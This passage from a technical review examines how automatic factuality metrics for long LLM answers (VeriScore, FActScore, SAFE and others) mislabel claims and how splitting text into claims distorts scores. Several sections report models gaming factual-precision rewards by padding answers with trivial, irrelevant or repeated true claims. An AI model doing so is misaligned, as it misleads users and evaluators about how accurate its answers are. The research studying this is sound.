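The measured value is too high because rarely mentioned facts count as suspect under both the score and the label. Real data could easily have this problem. A fact that few web pages mention is hard for a pipeline to verify, and if the fact was also rare in the model's training data, the model may state it in only a few of its samples.

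Min and colleagues give a real example of errors cancelling out. They compared several automatic methods of labelling claims against human labels, using the average precision of each system. In the table, "passages" are relevant extracts from Wikipedia. The word check estimates how likely each word of the claim is, and the combined method accepts a claim only if it passes both tests.

| Source of the labels | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
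|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama with passages and word check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

For text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, tossing a coin for each claim gives an average closer to the human figure than Llama with passages, although the coin is wrong about half the time. Adding the word check brings Llama within 1.4 points of the human figure for both systems. ChatGPT with passages is off by 5.1 and 6.8 points, but Min and colleagues found that it was better at judging individual claims. It mostly errs by accepting unsupported claims, which raises its average, while the combined Llama method errs in both directions and its errors largely cancel. The combined Llama method is therefore a worse source of labels for uncertainty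 research than ChatGPT with passages, even though its average is more accurate for these two systems.

Min and colleagues' headline error rate of under 2% also depends on choosing the best method for each system. The combined Llama method is off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, and a researcher with a new system would need human labels to know which method suits it. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between two automatic methods over 13 further sets of biographies, but this doesn't measure how well either method agrees with people.

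Errors can cancel out between human annotators too. In *LongEval*, Krishna and colleagues found that annotators' faithfulness scores for the same summary varied less when they judged small units, such as clauses, than when they rated the whole summary. Judging small units is therefore a good way to score summaries, but annotators may still disagree about individual units. If two annotators disagree on 5 of 25 claims, three in one direction and two in the other, their scores for the text differ by only 0.04.

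### An audit of 300 claims

The most direct evidence on VeriScore's individual verdicts comes from Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for making models more factual and scored its long answers with VeriScore. Almost none of the results were significantly better than the original model's, and choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than the training did. This led them to examine the labels.

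Two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. Two-thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to other factual prompts. The annotators did not see VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they read the sentence it came from and up to ten search results, then judged whether the results supported the claim, without using their own knowledge. If the evidence was inconclusive, they labelled the claim unsupported.

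| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. The 84% in the last row covers only the claims that both annotators labelled alike, which were probably easier than the 58 on which they disagreed. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims at all, so splitting the text into claims had failed on those items before any verdict.

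If 84% of each kind of label are right and the errors are independent of the uncertainty score, the label-error formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.68, or about 0.70, for a true AUROC of 0.80. In the audit, the consensus confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Using these shares as $a$ and $b$ in the formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.69.

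The separate shares are also more useful because the sample was not random. Amatya and colleagues balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims, and between claims that a language model had labelled relevant and irrelevant. A different proportion of accepted claims would change the overall 84% but would not necessarily change the two shares.

By these figures, about a third of VeriScore's rejections were mistakes, so the precision it reports is too low. In the untrained model's biographies, it accepted an average of 12.0 of 27.6 claims, or 43%. If the audit's shares applied to all these claims, the evidence would support 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones, or 62% overall. This estimate is rough because the shares come from the easier claims and combine two kinds of prompt.

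The audit tested how well VeriScore checks claims against the search results, not whether the search found the right pages. If a claim was true but the results did not mention it, VeriScore and the annotators would both label it unsupported, and the audit would count this as agreement. VeriScore's accuracy in identifying which claims are true could therefore be lower than 84%.

### Changing the source of evidence

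Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of the evidence by rechecking the biographies with the same verifier against passages from each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14 for the untrained model, and by about twenty percentage points for every method that produced long responses. About a quarter of the verdicts changed.

The ranking also changed. Two of the training methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored below the untrained model when VeriScore used web search and above it when VeriScore used Wikipedia, significantly so for FactGRPO. A researcher could reach a different conclusion about whether a method works by changing only the source of evidence.

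Web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. The main difference is therefore coverage, since one article leaves out many true details of a person's life. The verifier was also given only 25-word extracts from the article, so it may have missed some support in the rest of the text.

The human check of the Wikipedia verdicts was less favourable than the one for web search. On 142 claims, the two annotators' consensus confirmed 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. If the errors were independent, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.66.

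These figures are relevant to the studies by Bouchard and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, which used language models to label claims against Wikipedia. The error rates do not apply directly, because those studies used different graders and used the articles differently. But their tests would also count a true claim as wrong if the article omitted it, which could favour consistency scores as in the Marrant example.

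### Claims that lose their context

Some wrong verdicts come from errors in splitting an answer into claims. For *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE's splitter had extracted from answers to real users' questions. About 13% were incomplete, meaning that they no longer matched what was stated in the answer. In half of these, the splitter had dropped a condition. For example, it extracted the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more, but left out the answer's condition that demand for gold jewellery would have to disappear.

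The splitter also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, compared with 24.5 that it extracted. The annotators looked for missing relations between sentences, such as one event causing another. If an answer describes two events correctly but is wrong about whether one caused the other, a list of only the two events leaves out the error.

To see how much incomplete claims matter, Liu and colleagues had people complete them and then reran the verification. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the completed claims. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so incomplete claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were.

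The effect on ordinary text is probably smaller than this suggests. If 13% of claims are incomplete and repairing them changes a quarter of their verdicts, about 3% of all verdicts change. Liu and colleagues also ran this test on answers they had selected because SAFE split them badly. Biographies may be less affected, because their sentences depend less on one another than sentences in an argument do.

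The paper's own pipeline, VeriFact, uses three language models to find incomplete and missing claims and then repairs them. On the selected answers, GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, judged 22.5% of VeriFact's claims incomplete, compared with 56.7% for SAFE and 70.4% for FActScore. The way the answers were selected put SAFE at a disadvantage.

Splitting text too finely causes the opposite problem. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, inspected the claims SAFE had drawn from one 19-sentence answer and found problems with 39 of 57. SAFE extracted the uncheckable claim "The implications are significant" from a passage on the theory of knowledge, and repeated the same point about reason and logic in several claims. One answer cannot establish a general failure rate, but a statement that a pipeline counts four times has four times the weight in the average.

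Splitting also varies from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

### A small gap made of larger ones

Wan and colleagues also compared several pipelines with people on the same long answers. They took 100 questions from five existing collections, had four models answer each one, and had ten annotators correct the claims and verdicts for all 400 answers. The work took more than 500 hours. Their measure, F1@K′, combines precision with a penalty when the number of supported claims differs from the number of claims people would extract from the answer.

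| Pipeline | Average score | Gap from the human score of 0.792 | Average gap in the number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 7.3 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 0.127 | 21.3 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 14.3 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 0.195 | 9.1 |

FaStFact, the researchers' own pipeline, comes much closer to the human score than the others. It reads long stretches of text at once, which reduces repetition. It accepts the language model's own verdict on a claim if the model is confident enough, and checks the rest against whole web pages. But the annotators worked by correcting FaStFact's output, so they may have kept some claims and verdicts that they would not have written themselves, which would bring the human score closer to FaStFact's.

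The gap of 0.012 also hides larger gaps on the separate collections:

| Collection | Human score | FaStFact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 |
| LongFact | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 |
| FactcheckBench | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 |
| ExpertQA | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 |
| HelloBench | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 |

FaStFact scores the biographies much too high and the other four collections too low, so the differences nearly cancel when averaged. The average absolute difference is 0.073, six times the headline figure. The biographies have the largest error, and they are the most relevant collection for uncertainty research, which often uses them.

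When labelling individual claims as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, the annotators agreed with FaStFact 93% of the time overall and 88% of the time on biographies. These agreement rates are more useful for judging FaStFact's labels than the gap in the average, although the annotators' starting point may have raised them too.

VeriScore's scores are too high in this comparison, whereas the audit by Amatya and colleagues suggests that the precision it reports is too low. Both results can be right. Wan and colleagues used different answers and a score that also depends on the number of claims, and they corrected the claim lists before calculating the human score. Amatya and colleagues accepted VeriScore's claim list and checked its verdicts against the search results. Repeated or incomplete claims can raise a score while wrong rejections lower it.

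Whole web pages do give a verifier more evidence than search snippets. The pages that FaStFact retrieved averaged about 7,050 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. Wan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the false claim that the smartphone market grew by 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found too little evidence in the snippets to judge the claim. FaStFact found yearly sales figures and marked it as refuted. Its reason, that growth had varied from year to year, was weak, but the verdict was right because the figures imply average growth of about 37% a year. The two verdicts would count the same in the final score, because both pipelines treat a lack of evidence as "unsupported". Longer evidence changes a binary label mainly when it confirms a true claim that the snippets leave open.

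### What an average of equal claims leaves out

Even if every verdict were right, factual precision would give each claim the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, traces this rule to the guidelines in *LongEval*. In the Marrant biography, getting her profession wrong would lower the score as much as getting the year of her appointment wrong.

When all claims count equally, a model can raise its score by adding true claims that nobody asked for. Amatya and colleagues asked a model for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. VeriScore accepted claims such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens", and a training reward based on its verdicts gave the answer 0.93 for factuality. For every method that wrote long responses, roughly two-fifths of the biographies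 contained supported but irrelevant claims.

When Amatya and colleagues had a language model filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on other factual prompts. These drops are upper limits because the filter also removed relevant claims. By consensus, annotators agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant.

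The published shares imply that irrelevant claims count as failures in FActScore's human labels, just like unsupported ones. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results, so excluding irrelevant claims would raise its precision from 71.5% to about 85%, while ChatGPT's would rise only from 58.3% to about 65%. A true but irrelevant sentence can therefore raise a response's VeriScore and lower its FActScore.

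One way to judge a claim's importance is by its relevance to the user's question. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Wanner and colleagues that classifies claims this way, but argues that veterinary medicine needs a different standard, because a claim can be dangerous whether or not it is central to the question. A wrong drug dose can harm an animal, while a wrong year for a cited study hardly matters.

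Their pipeline, VetScore, checks claims in veterinary answers against the excerpts that the answers cite. A language model also rates how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 for no clinical consequence to 5 for direct harm to the patient. If $w_i$ is the harm rating of claim $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 if they do not, the score is

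$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}\,(1 - v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426.$$

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if all five harm ratings are equally common, the claims rated 5 carry half the total weight. Suppose an answer has five claims, one with each rating, and only one claim lacks support. Factual precision is 0.80 whichever claim it is. The weighted score is 0.99 if the unsupported claim is rated 1, and 0.50 if it is rated 5.

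Veterinary students, recent graduates and practising vets labelled 4,986 claims, with three people for each claim. They agreed less about harm (Krippendorff's alpha 0.46) than about support (0.62). Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighting by harm therefore adds a judgement on which experts differ.

Kartáč and colleagues then correlated the automatic scores with scores calculated from the experts' labels. The table shows the results when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the judge, with and without harm ratings.

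| Human score used for comparison | With harm ratings | Without harm ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for each passage | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Weighted score for each answer | 0.772 | 0.788 |
| Total unsupported harm in each passage | 0.740 | 0.666 |

The harm ratings clearly improve agreement only in the last row, which measures total unsupported harm instead of its share. For the two weighted scores, leaving out the ratings slightly improves agreement. The experts never rated whole passages. Kartáč and colleagues calculated the human scores from the experts' separate labels with their own formula, so the correlations do not show whether vets would find a weighted score more useful than a plain average.

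Like factual precision, VetScore ignores omissions, so leaving out a warning doesn't lower the score. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case in which a model trained with FAITH, one of their methods, wrote biographies averaging three words. These contained 0.4 supported claims on average and had the highest precision of all six models.

The usual remedy is F1@K, which Agnimo and colleagues used with a target $K$ of 32 supported claims. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses of the models under test, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. In Amatya and colleagues' data, raising $K$ from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. F1@K also does not account for which facts are missing, so ten trivial facts about Marrant's garden would count as much as ten about her life.

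Liu and colleagues measure omission more directly by comparing each answer with a list of reference facts. For questions from Reddit, the list comes from several highly rated human answers. For other questions, it comes from the answers of four language models. The researchers also tested some of these models, which may have inflated those models' results. One question asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B correctly replied that the country had no official language at the federal level but gave no reason, so its precision was 100% and its recall, the share of reference facts it covered, was 34%.

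Across all the questions, GPT-4o had a precision of 83% and a recall of 52%. On the Reddit questions alone, its precision was 81% but its recall was only 17%. An answer with recall that low can still be good, because the list combines facts from several people and no single reply would include them all.

A claim-level uncertainty score cannot flag an omission, because there is no claim to score. Filtering claims by this score can even cause omissions. If a program deletes the claim that Marrant described two orchid species because few other samples mention it, factual precision hardly changes, but the reader never learns about them.

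## Experiments that alter the text or the way it is split

An audit can show that a pipeline gave a wrong verdict, but ordinary answers differ in so many ways that the reason is often unclear. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Researchers can rearrange or pad a text and score it again, or keep the text and split it differently. If a text gets worse but its score stays the same or rises, that change must be responsible for the mismatch. The repetition test on ROUGE-L labels used this design. Such a test doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because researchers created the problem themselves.

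### True statements in a false order

Factual precision ignores the order of the claims, so rearranging a text leaves the score unchanged as long as the splitter returns the same claims. Suppose these four events took place at Marrant's garden in this order:

> The orchid collection died. Two gardeners resigned. Marrant took over the garden. She opened a new greenhouse.

A second version moves the first two sentences to the end:

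> Marrant took over the garden. She opened a new greenhouse. The orchid collection died. Two gardeners resigned.

Readers of the second version will probably conclude that Marrant's management killed the orchids and drove the gardeners away. Each statement is still true by itself, so both versions have a factual precision of 1.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with instructions that each event happened after the previous ones, so the stories give a false order of events rather than the true order told in flashbacks. Each summary has four versions, from heavily to lightly shuffled.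 Annotators checked 200 of the stories and found the events intact in at least 98% at every level of shuffling.

The table shows the AUROC for telling the correct summaries from the rearranged stories, given the full book text or episode transcript.

| Evaluator | What it scores | Heaviest shuffle | Lightest shuffle | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Claims | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
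| ROUGE-L | Whole text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | Claims and their order | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore is at chance, as expected from its formula. ROUGE-L and AlignScore are slightly above chance, but they do no better when the stories are shuffled more heavily, so they are probably responding to something other than order. That could be wording, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the rearranged stories but not the original summaries. The whole-text judge does better on heavily shuffled stories than on lightly shuffled ones, which suggests that it detects some changes of order.

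DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' remedy. It separates events from descriptions, such as someone's nationality, and checks each against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D.$$

Here $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and $\alpha$ is the share of facts that are events. The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the rearranged garden story, four of the six pairs are in the wrong order, so $S_{EO}$ is 1/3. Because the text has no descriptions, the DoveScore is also 1/3. Adding the true description that Marrant was Belgian would raise it to 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2, or about 0.47.

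DoveScore's average AUROC is 0.15 higher than FActScore's with the same underlying model, but only 0.01 higher than that of the model judging the whole text. On the lightest shuffle, DoveScore does slightly worse than whole-text judging. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. A stronger one might do better at both tasks, but it would not help FActScore, because the individual verdicts in a rearranged story are already right.

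### Trivial facts in new words

Repetition can also inflate factual precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, had a language model write an ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami, which had a factual precision of 81.5%. They then asked for one obvious fact about Rami, repeated in different words. The model wrote several times that Rami played football, and the precision of this text was 100%.

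Beyond that single example, the researchers trained two models to write this way. The table shows the factual precision of the biographies these models wrote, as measured by FActScore and SAFE, with and without the Core filter described below.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to write obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
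| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trained to write obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2 is a much weaker model than Mistral, yet it scores higher when it states obvious facts than Mistral does with ordinary biographies. In a stricter test, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added sentences from the trained models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies had a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

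Core works between splitting and checking. An entailment model tests whether each claim follows from the text it came from and whether any claim entails another. Core then chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on two conditions: no chosen claim may entail another, and a minimum share of the chosen claims must follow from the text. The weight of a claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = \min_{h} \left(-\log p(c \mid h)\right),$$

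where $h$ ranges over statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists". A claim that is nearly certain given one of these statements has a weight close to zero. Core discards claims that such a statement entails.

Suppose a text yields four claims: that Marrant was a Belgian botanist, that she was a botanist from Belgium, that she worked in botany, and that she was born in 1911. Only the birth year is wrong, so the precision is 0.75. The first two claims entail each other, and both entail the third. Core keeps only the birth year and one of the first two claims, which lowers the precision to 0.5.

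Repetition is also common in ordinary biographies, but it hardly affects their average factual precision. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) applied Core to biographies by 12 language models. Core reduced the number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, but factual precision fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, so true and false claims must have been repeated at similar rates. Repetition is therefore most dangerous when factual precision is used as a training reward, because a model can learn to repeat its safest claims.

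### True claims about different people

A biography can consist entirely of true claims and still describe no real person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave language models passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to another Dick Hanley, from American football. The biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

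Chiang and Lee propose a different rule, D-FActScore. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Annotators applied both rules to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 |
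| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 |

The biographies are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the rule. The ranking also changes, with Llama ahead of Tulu under FActScore and behind it under D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama's tendency to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate but doesn't make clear whom it describes.

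An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it found a difference of only 8.9 points for Llama, about half the difference the annotators found. Ordinary requests should produce fewer merged biographies than this test, which used ambiguous names and often supplied passages about several people. FActScore's original biographies could not have revealed the problem, because Min and colleagues left out people with ambiguous names.

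### The same text, split in different ways

Other experiments keep the text and change the method that splits it into claims. Wanner and colleagues give the example of a false sentence about Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Plain splitting produces three claims, two of which are true: that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing.

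Claims like these have lost their context, including whom "he" refers to. A second step can rewrite each claim to restore that context, but all three claims then include the 1930s and are false. If the sentence is rewritten before it is split, it also includes the fact that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. This adds a fourth claim, and three of the four are true. The sentence's precision is therefore 2/3 without rewriting, 0 with rewriting after the split and 3/4 with rewriting before it.

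DnDScore tries to avoid this problem by giving the checker both the small claim and a version of it with context. The checker uses the context to understand the claim but judges only the claim itself. The next table shows average results for the same biographies, checked against the same Wikipedia pages.

| What the checker received | Average factual precision |
|---|---|
| Small claims alone | 33.0% |
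| Small claims rewritten to include context | 46.0% |
| Claims split from sentences that already included added context | 44.6% |
| Small claims, with the original sentence as context | 41.5% |
| Claims split from rewritten sentences, with the rewritten sentence as context | 61.5% |

The highest average is almost twice the lowest, even though the biographies were the same. A version of DnDScore that produces the small claims and their context together also changed 17% of the verdicts on those claims, nearly all from unsupported to supported. Some of the original rejections were plainly wrong. For example, the checker rejected "She has appeared in several television series" until the context named Susan Sarandon.

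Added context can also be wrong. One rewritten claim gave the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, which made the true claim that he began a wrestling career look false. DnDScore still accepted the claim about his career. Wanner and colleagues report that a human evaluation of some of the changed verdicts supports their method. However, a shift in one direction could come partly from a more lenient checker, and the averages alone do not show which procedure is most accurate.

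Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, examined the claims themselves. They ran four splitters on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers and had GPT-4o assess the results, with manual checks of small samples. Their own splitter, Claimify, removes uncheckable material before splitting and skips sentences whose meaning it cannot settle from the context. Another of the four, DnD, is the splitter Wanner and colleagues developed for DnDScore.

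The table shows how many claims each splitter produced, how many followed from the answer, and how much of the checkable content the claims covered. For the last column, GPT-4o added all the missing context to a claim. The researchers then searched for evidence for the original and expanded versions and compared the verdicts.

| Splitter | Claims | Follow from the answer | Checkable content covered | Verdicts that differ with full context |
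|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

The number of claims varies almost fourfold between splitters. VeriScore produces the fewest and leaves out much of the checkable content, while DnD covers the most but adds more claims that the answer doesn't support. The last column hardly varies, so none of the splitters avoids the problem of missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may show that he opposes them in health care, and the checker may then reject the claim.

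Verdicts changed in both directions, and the changes largely cancelled out. For Claimify, 6.5% of the claims lost their support when the context was complete and 5.0% gained it. Average precision would therefore fall by only 1.5 points, even though more than a tenth of the labels differ. Some of these changes may come from the search, since a longer claim can retrieve different pages.

Correcting a good splitter's obvious mistakes can have little effect on the score. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 passages from their veterinary data and found flawed splits in 11. After they corrected these by hand and reran the checker, the scores of those 11 passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. Wanner and colleagues found a much larger range because they changed the whole procedure, including what the checker sees.

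### When splitting helps the checker

Splitting a text makes each judgement simpler but adds opportunities for error. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) measured the combined effect by having checkers decide whether a whole text was supported, with and without splitting. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts. Random guessing would score 50%. The single claims come from Wikipedia and the answers from ChatGPT. MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents, and Wice is a splitter from earlier work on Wikipedia claims.

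| Texts and checker | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | Wice splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Single claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| Answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On single claims, FActScore's splitter helps AlignScore, the weaker checker, by 2 points and costs MiniCheck 9. On the longer answers, MiniCheck gains slightly from two of the three splitters. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. Let $e$ be the error from a single search for evidence, and $E$ the combined error from splitting and from all the searches that follow. Splitting helps if

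$$A(k_{\text{split}})(1-E) > A(k_{\text{whole}})(1-e).$$

Suppose $E$ is 0.15 and $e$ is 0.05. Without these errors, a weak checker might have an accuracy of 0.70 on whole texts and 0.90 on small claims. With them, its accuracy still improves, from 0.67 to 0.77. A strong checker with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.94 without the errors gets worse with them, falling from 0.84 on whole texts to 0.80 on small claims. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error terms separately, so the formula is a plausible but untested explanation.

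To test whether length matters, they put the preceding sentences in front of each Wikipedia claim. MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting the longer texts now raised accuracy by up to 1 point. But these texts kept the labels of the original claims, so a text could be labelled "supported" even if an added sentence was not supported. This mislabelling may explain part of the fall. In the opposite test, they cut the ChatGPT answers into short claims, and accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points when they split these claims further.

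Correcting errors in the splits can recover much of the lost accuracy. FActScore's splitter tends to break text into redundant fragments, while VeriScore's tends to leave out context. Hu and colleagues had a language model identify such errors and revise the claims. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the revisions raised accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore's splitter, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting. Accuracy with VeriScore's splitter rose by only 1 point.

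The benefit of splitting a claim also depends on the evidence supplied with each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours and had annotators mark the evidence for each part. A language model that judged the whole claims had an F1 of 0.56. When it also received the parts, each with its own evidence and the correct verdict, F1 rose to 0.63. When each part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, F1 was 0.59, and the gain was not clearly significant.

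With well-matched evidence but without the correct verdicts on the parts, F1 fell to 0.55, slightly below the result without splitting. On MMM-Fact, a fact-checking collection that has neither evidence nor verdicts for the parts, splitting lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. Most pipelines have to find the evidence and produce the verdicts themselves, so the gain to 0.63 is closer to an upper limit than to what they would normally achieve.

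Splitting a claim helps most when one part is false and the rest are true. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), the checker accepted the claim that a gene variant increases two proteins' harmful activity in neurons and thereby causes certain neurons to degenerate. After the claim was split, the checker accepted the two statements about the proteins and correctly rejected the one about degeneration. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* likewise found that claims with several parts were often accepted on partial evidence when the splitter left them whole.

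### Keeping qualifiers with their claims

If a splitter separates a date or condition from a claim, the checker may misread the claim, but if they stay together, one wrong date makes the entire claim count as false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers such as a time, place, cause or condition. It checks these parts together but scores them separately.

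For example, in the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, TriQua records the population as the main fact and the year and the exclusion as two qualifiers. The checker receives all three together and marks any that are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3, while VeriScore, which treats it as a single claim, would give it 0. In the Marrant biography, the statement about the appointment would score 1/2, because Marrant did direct the garden but the date is wrong.

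Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared automatic scores with human scores for factual precision on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, running each method with five language models. TriQua's average error was 0.079 to 0.085, and VeriScore's was 0.087 to 0.090. RefChecker, which uses the same three-part facts without qualifiers, had an average error of 0.085 to 0.101, though it sometimes ranked the biographies slightly better than TriQua did. When TriQua scored each claim as a whole instead of in parts, its error rose to between 0.092 and 0.101. The comparison may favour TriQua somewhat, because the human scores also count small facts separately.

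The same paper shows that even this kind of splitting may not help with short claims. On a set of claims that came with their evidence, a language model that judged each claim directly had an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. With a smaller model, direct judgement scored 87.6 and TriQua 83.5. TriQua was too strict because it rejected a whole claim if it rejected any part of it. The test did not require searching for evidence, a step in which smaller claims might have helped. *ElementCheck* (2026) takes a related approach to long texts, adjusting the size of the unit to the complexity of the claim while keeping the structure of the original text.

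### What better splitting can repair

Better splitting can expose an error if the error can be written as a false claim. This is possible for errors hidden by unclear pronouns, lost conditions or lost dates. Filtering the list of claims, as Core does, deals with repetition. Better splitting can also partly solve the problem of merged identities. For example, "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of somebody, but "Dick Hanley the swimmer died in 1970" is false. To expose such errors, the splitter must give the same identity in every claim about what appears to be the same person, which it cannot do if it treats each sentence separately.

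Scoring methods can also be repaired to check relations that a text states explicitly. Chiang and Lee mention a sentence that says Tokyo has a population of about 14 million because of the height of Mount Fuji. Splitting it into a fact about the city and a fact about the mountain gives two true claims and drops the false explanation. DoveScore would probably also give the sentence full marks, because both facts are descriptions and have no order. TriQua allows causes as qualifiers, so it could record the false explanation and mark it wrong.

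The rearranged garden story is harder because no word in it states the false relation. A splitter could add a claim about the order of each pair of events. The story's four events would give six such claims, four of them false, so the precision over all ten claims (four about events and six about order) would be 0.6. But 25 events would give 300 order claims, so checking the events together, as DoveScore does, is more practical.

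Even a correct order can lead readers to a false conclusion about cause or blame. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, cites work by Chan and colleagues on claims that are logically sound but mislead because readers infer more than the evidence supports. The survey also found no criterion in the literature to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth.
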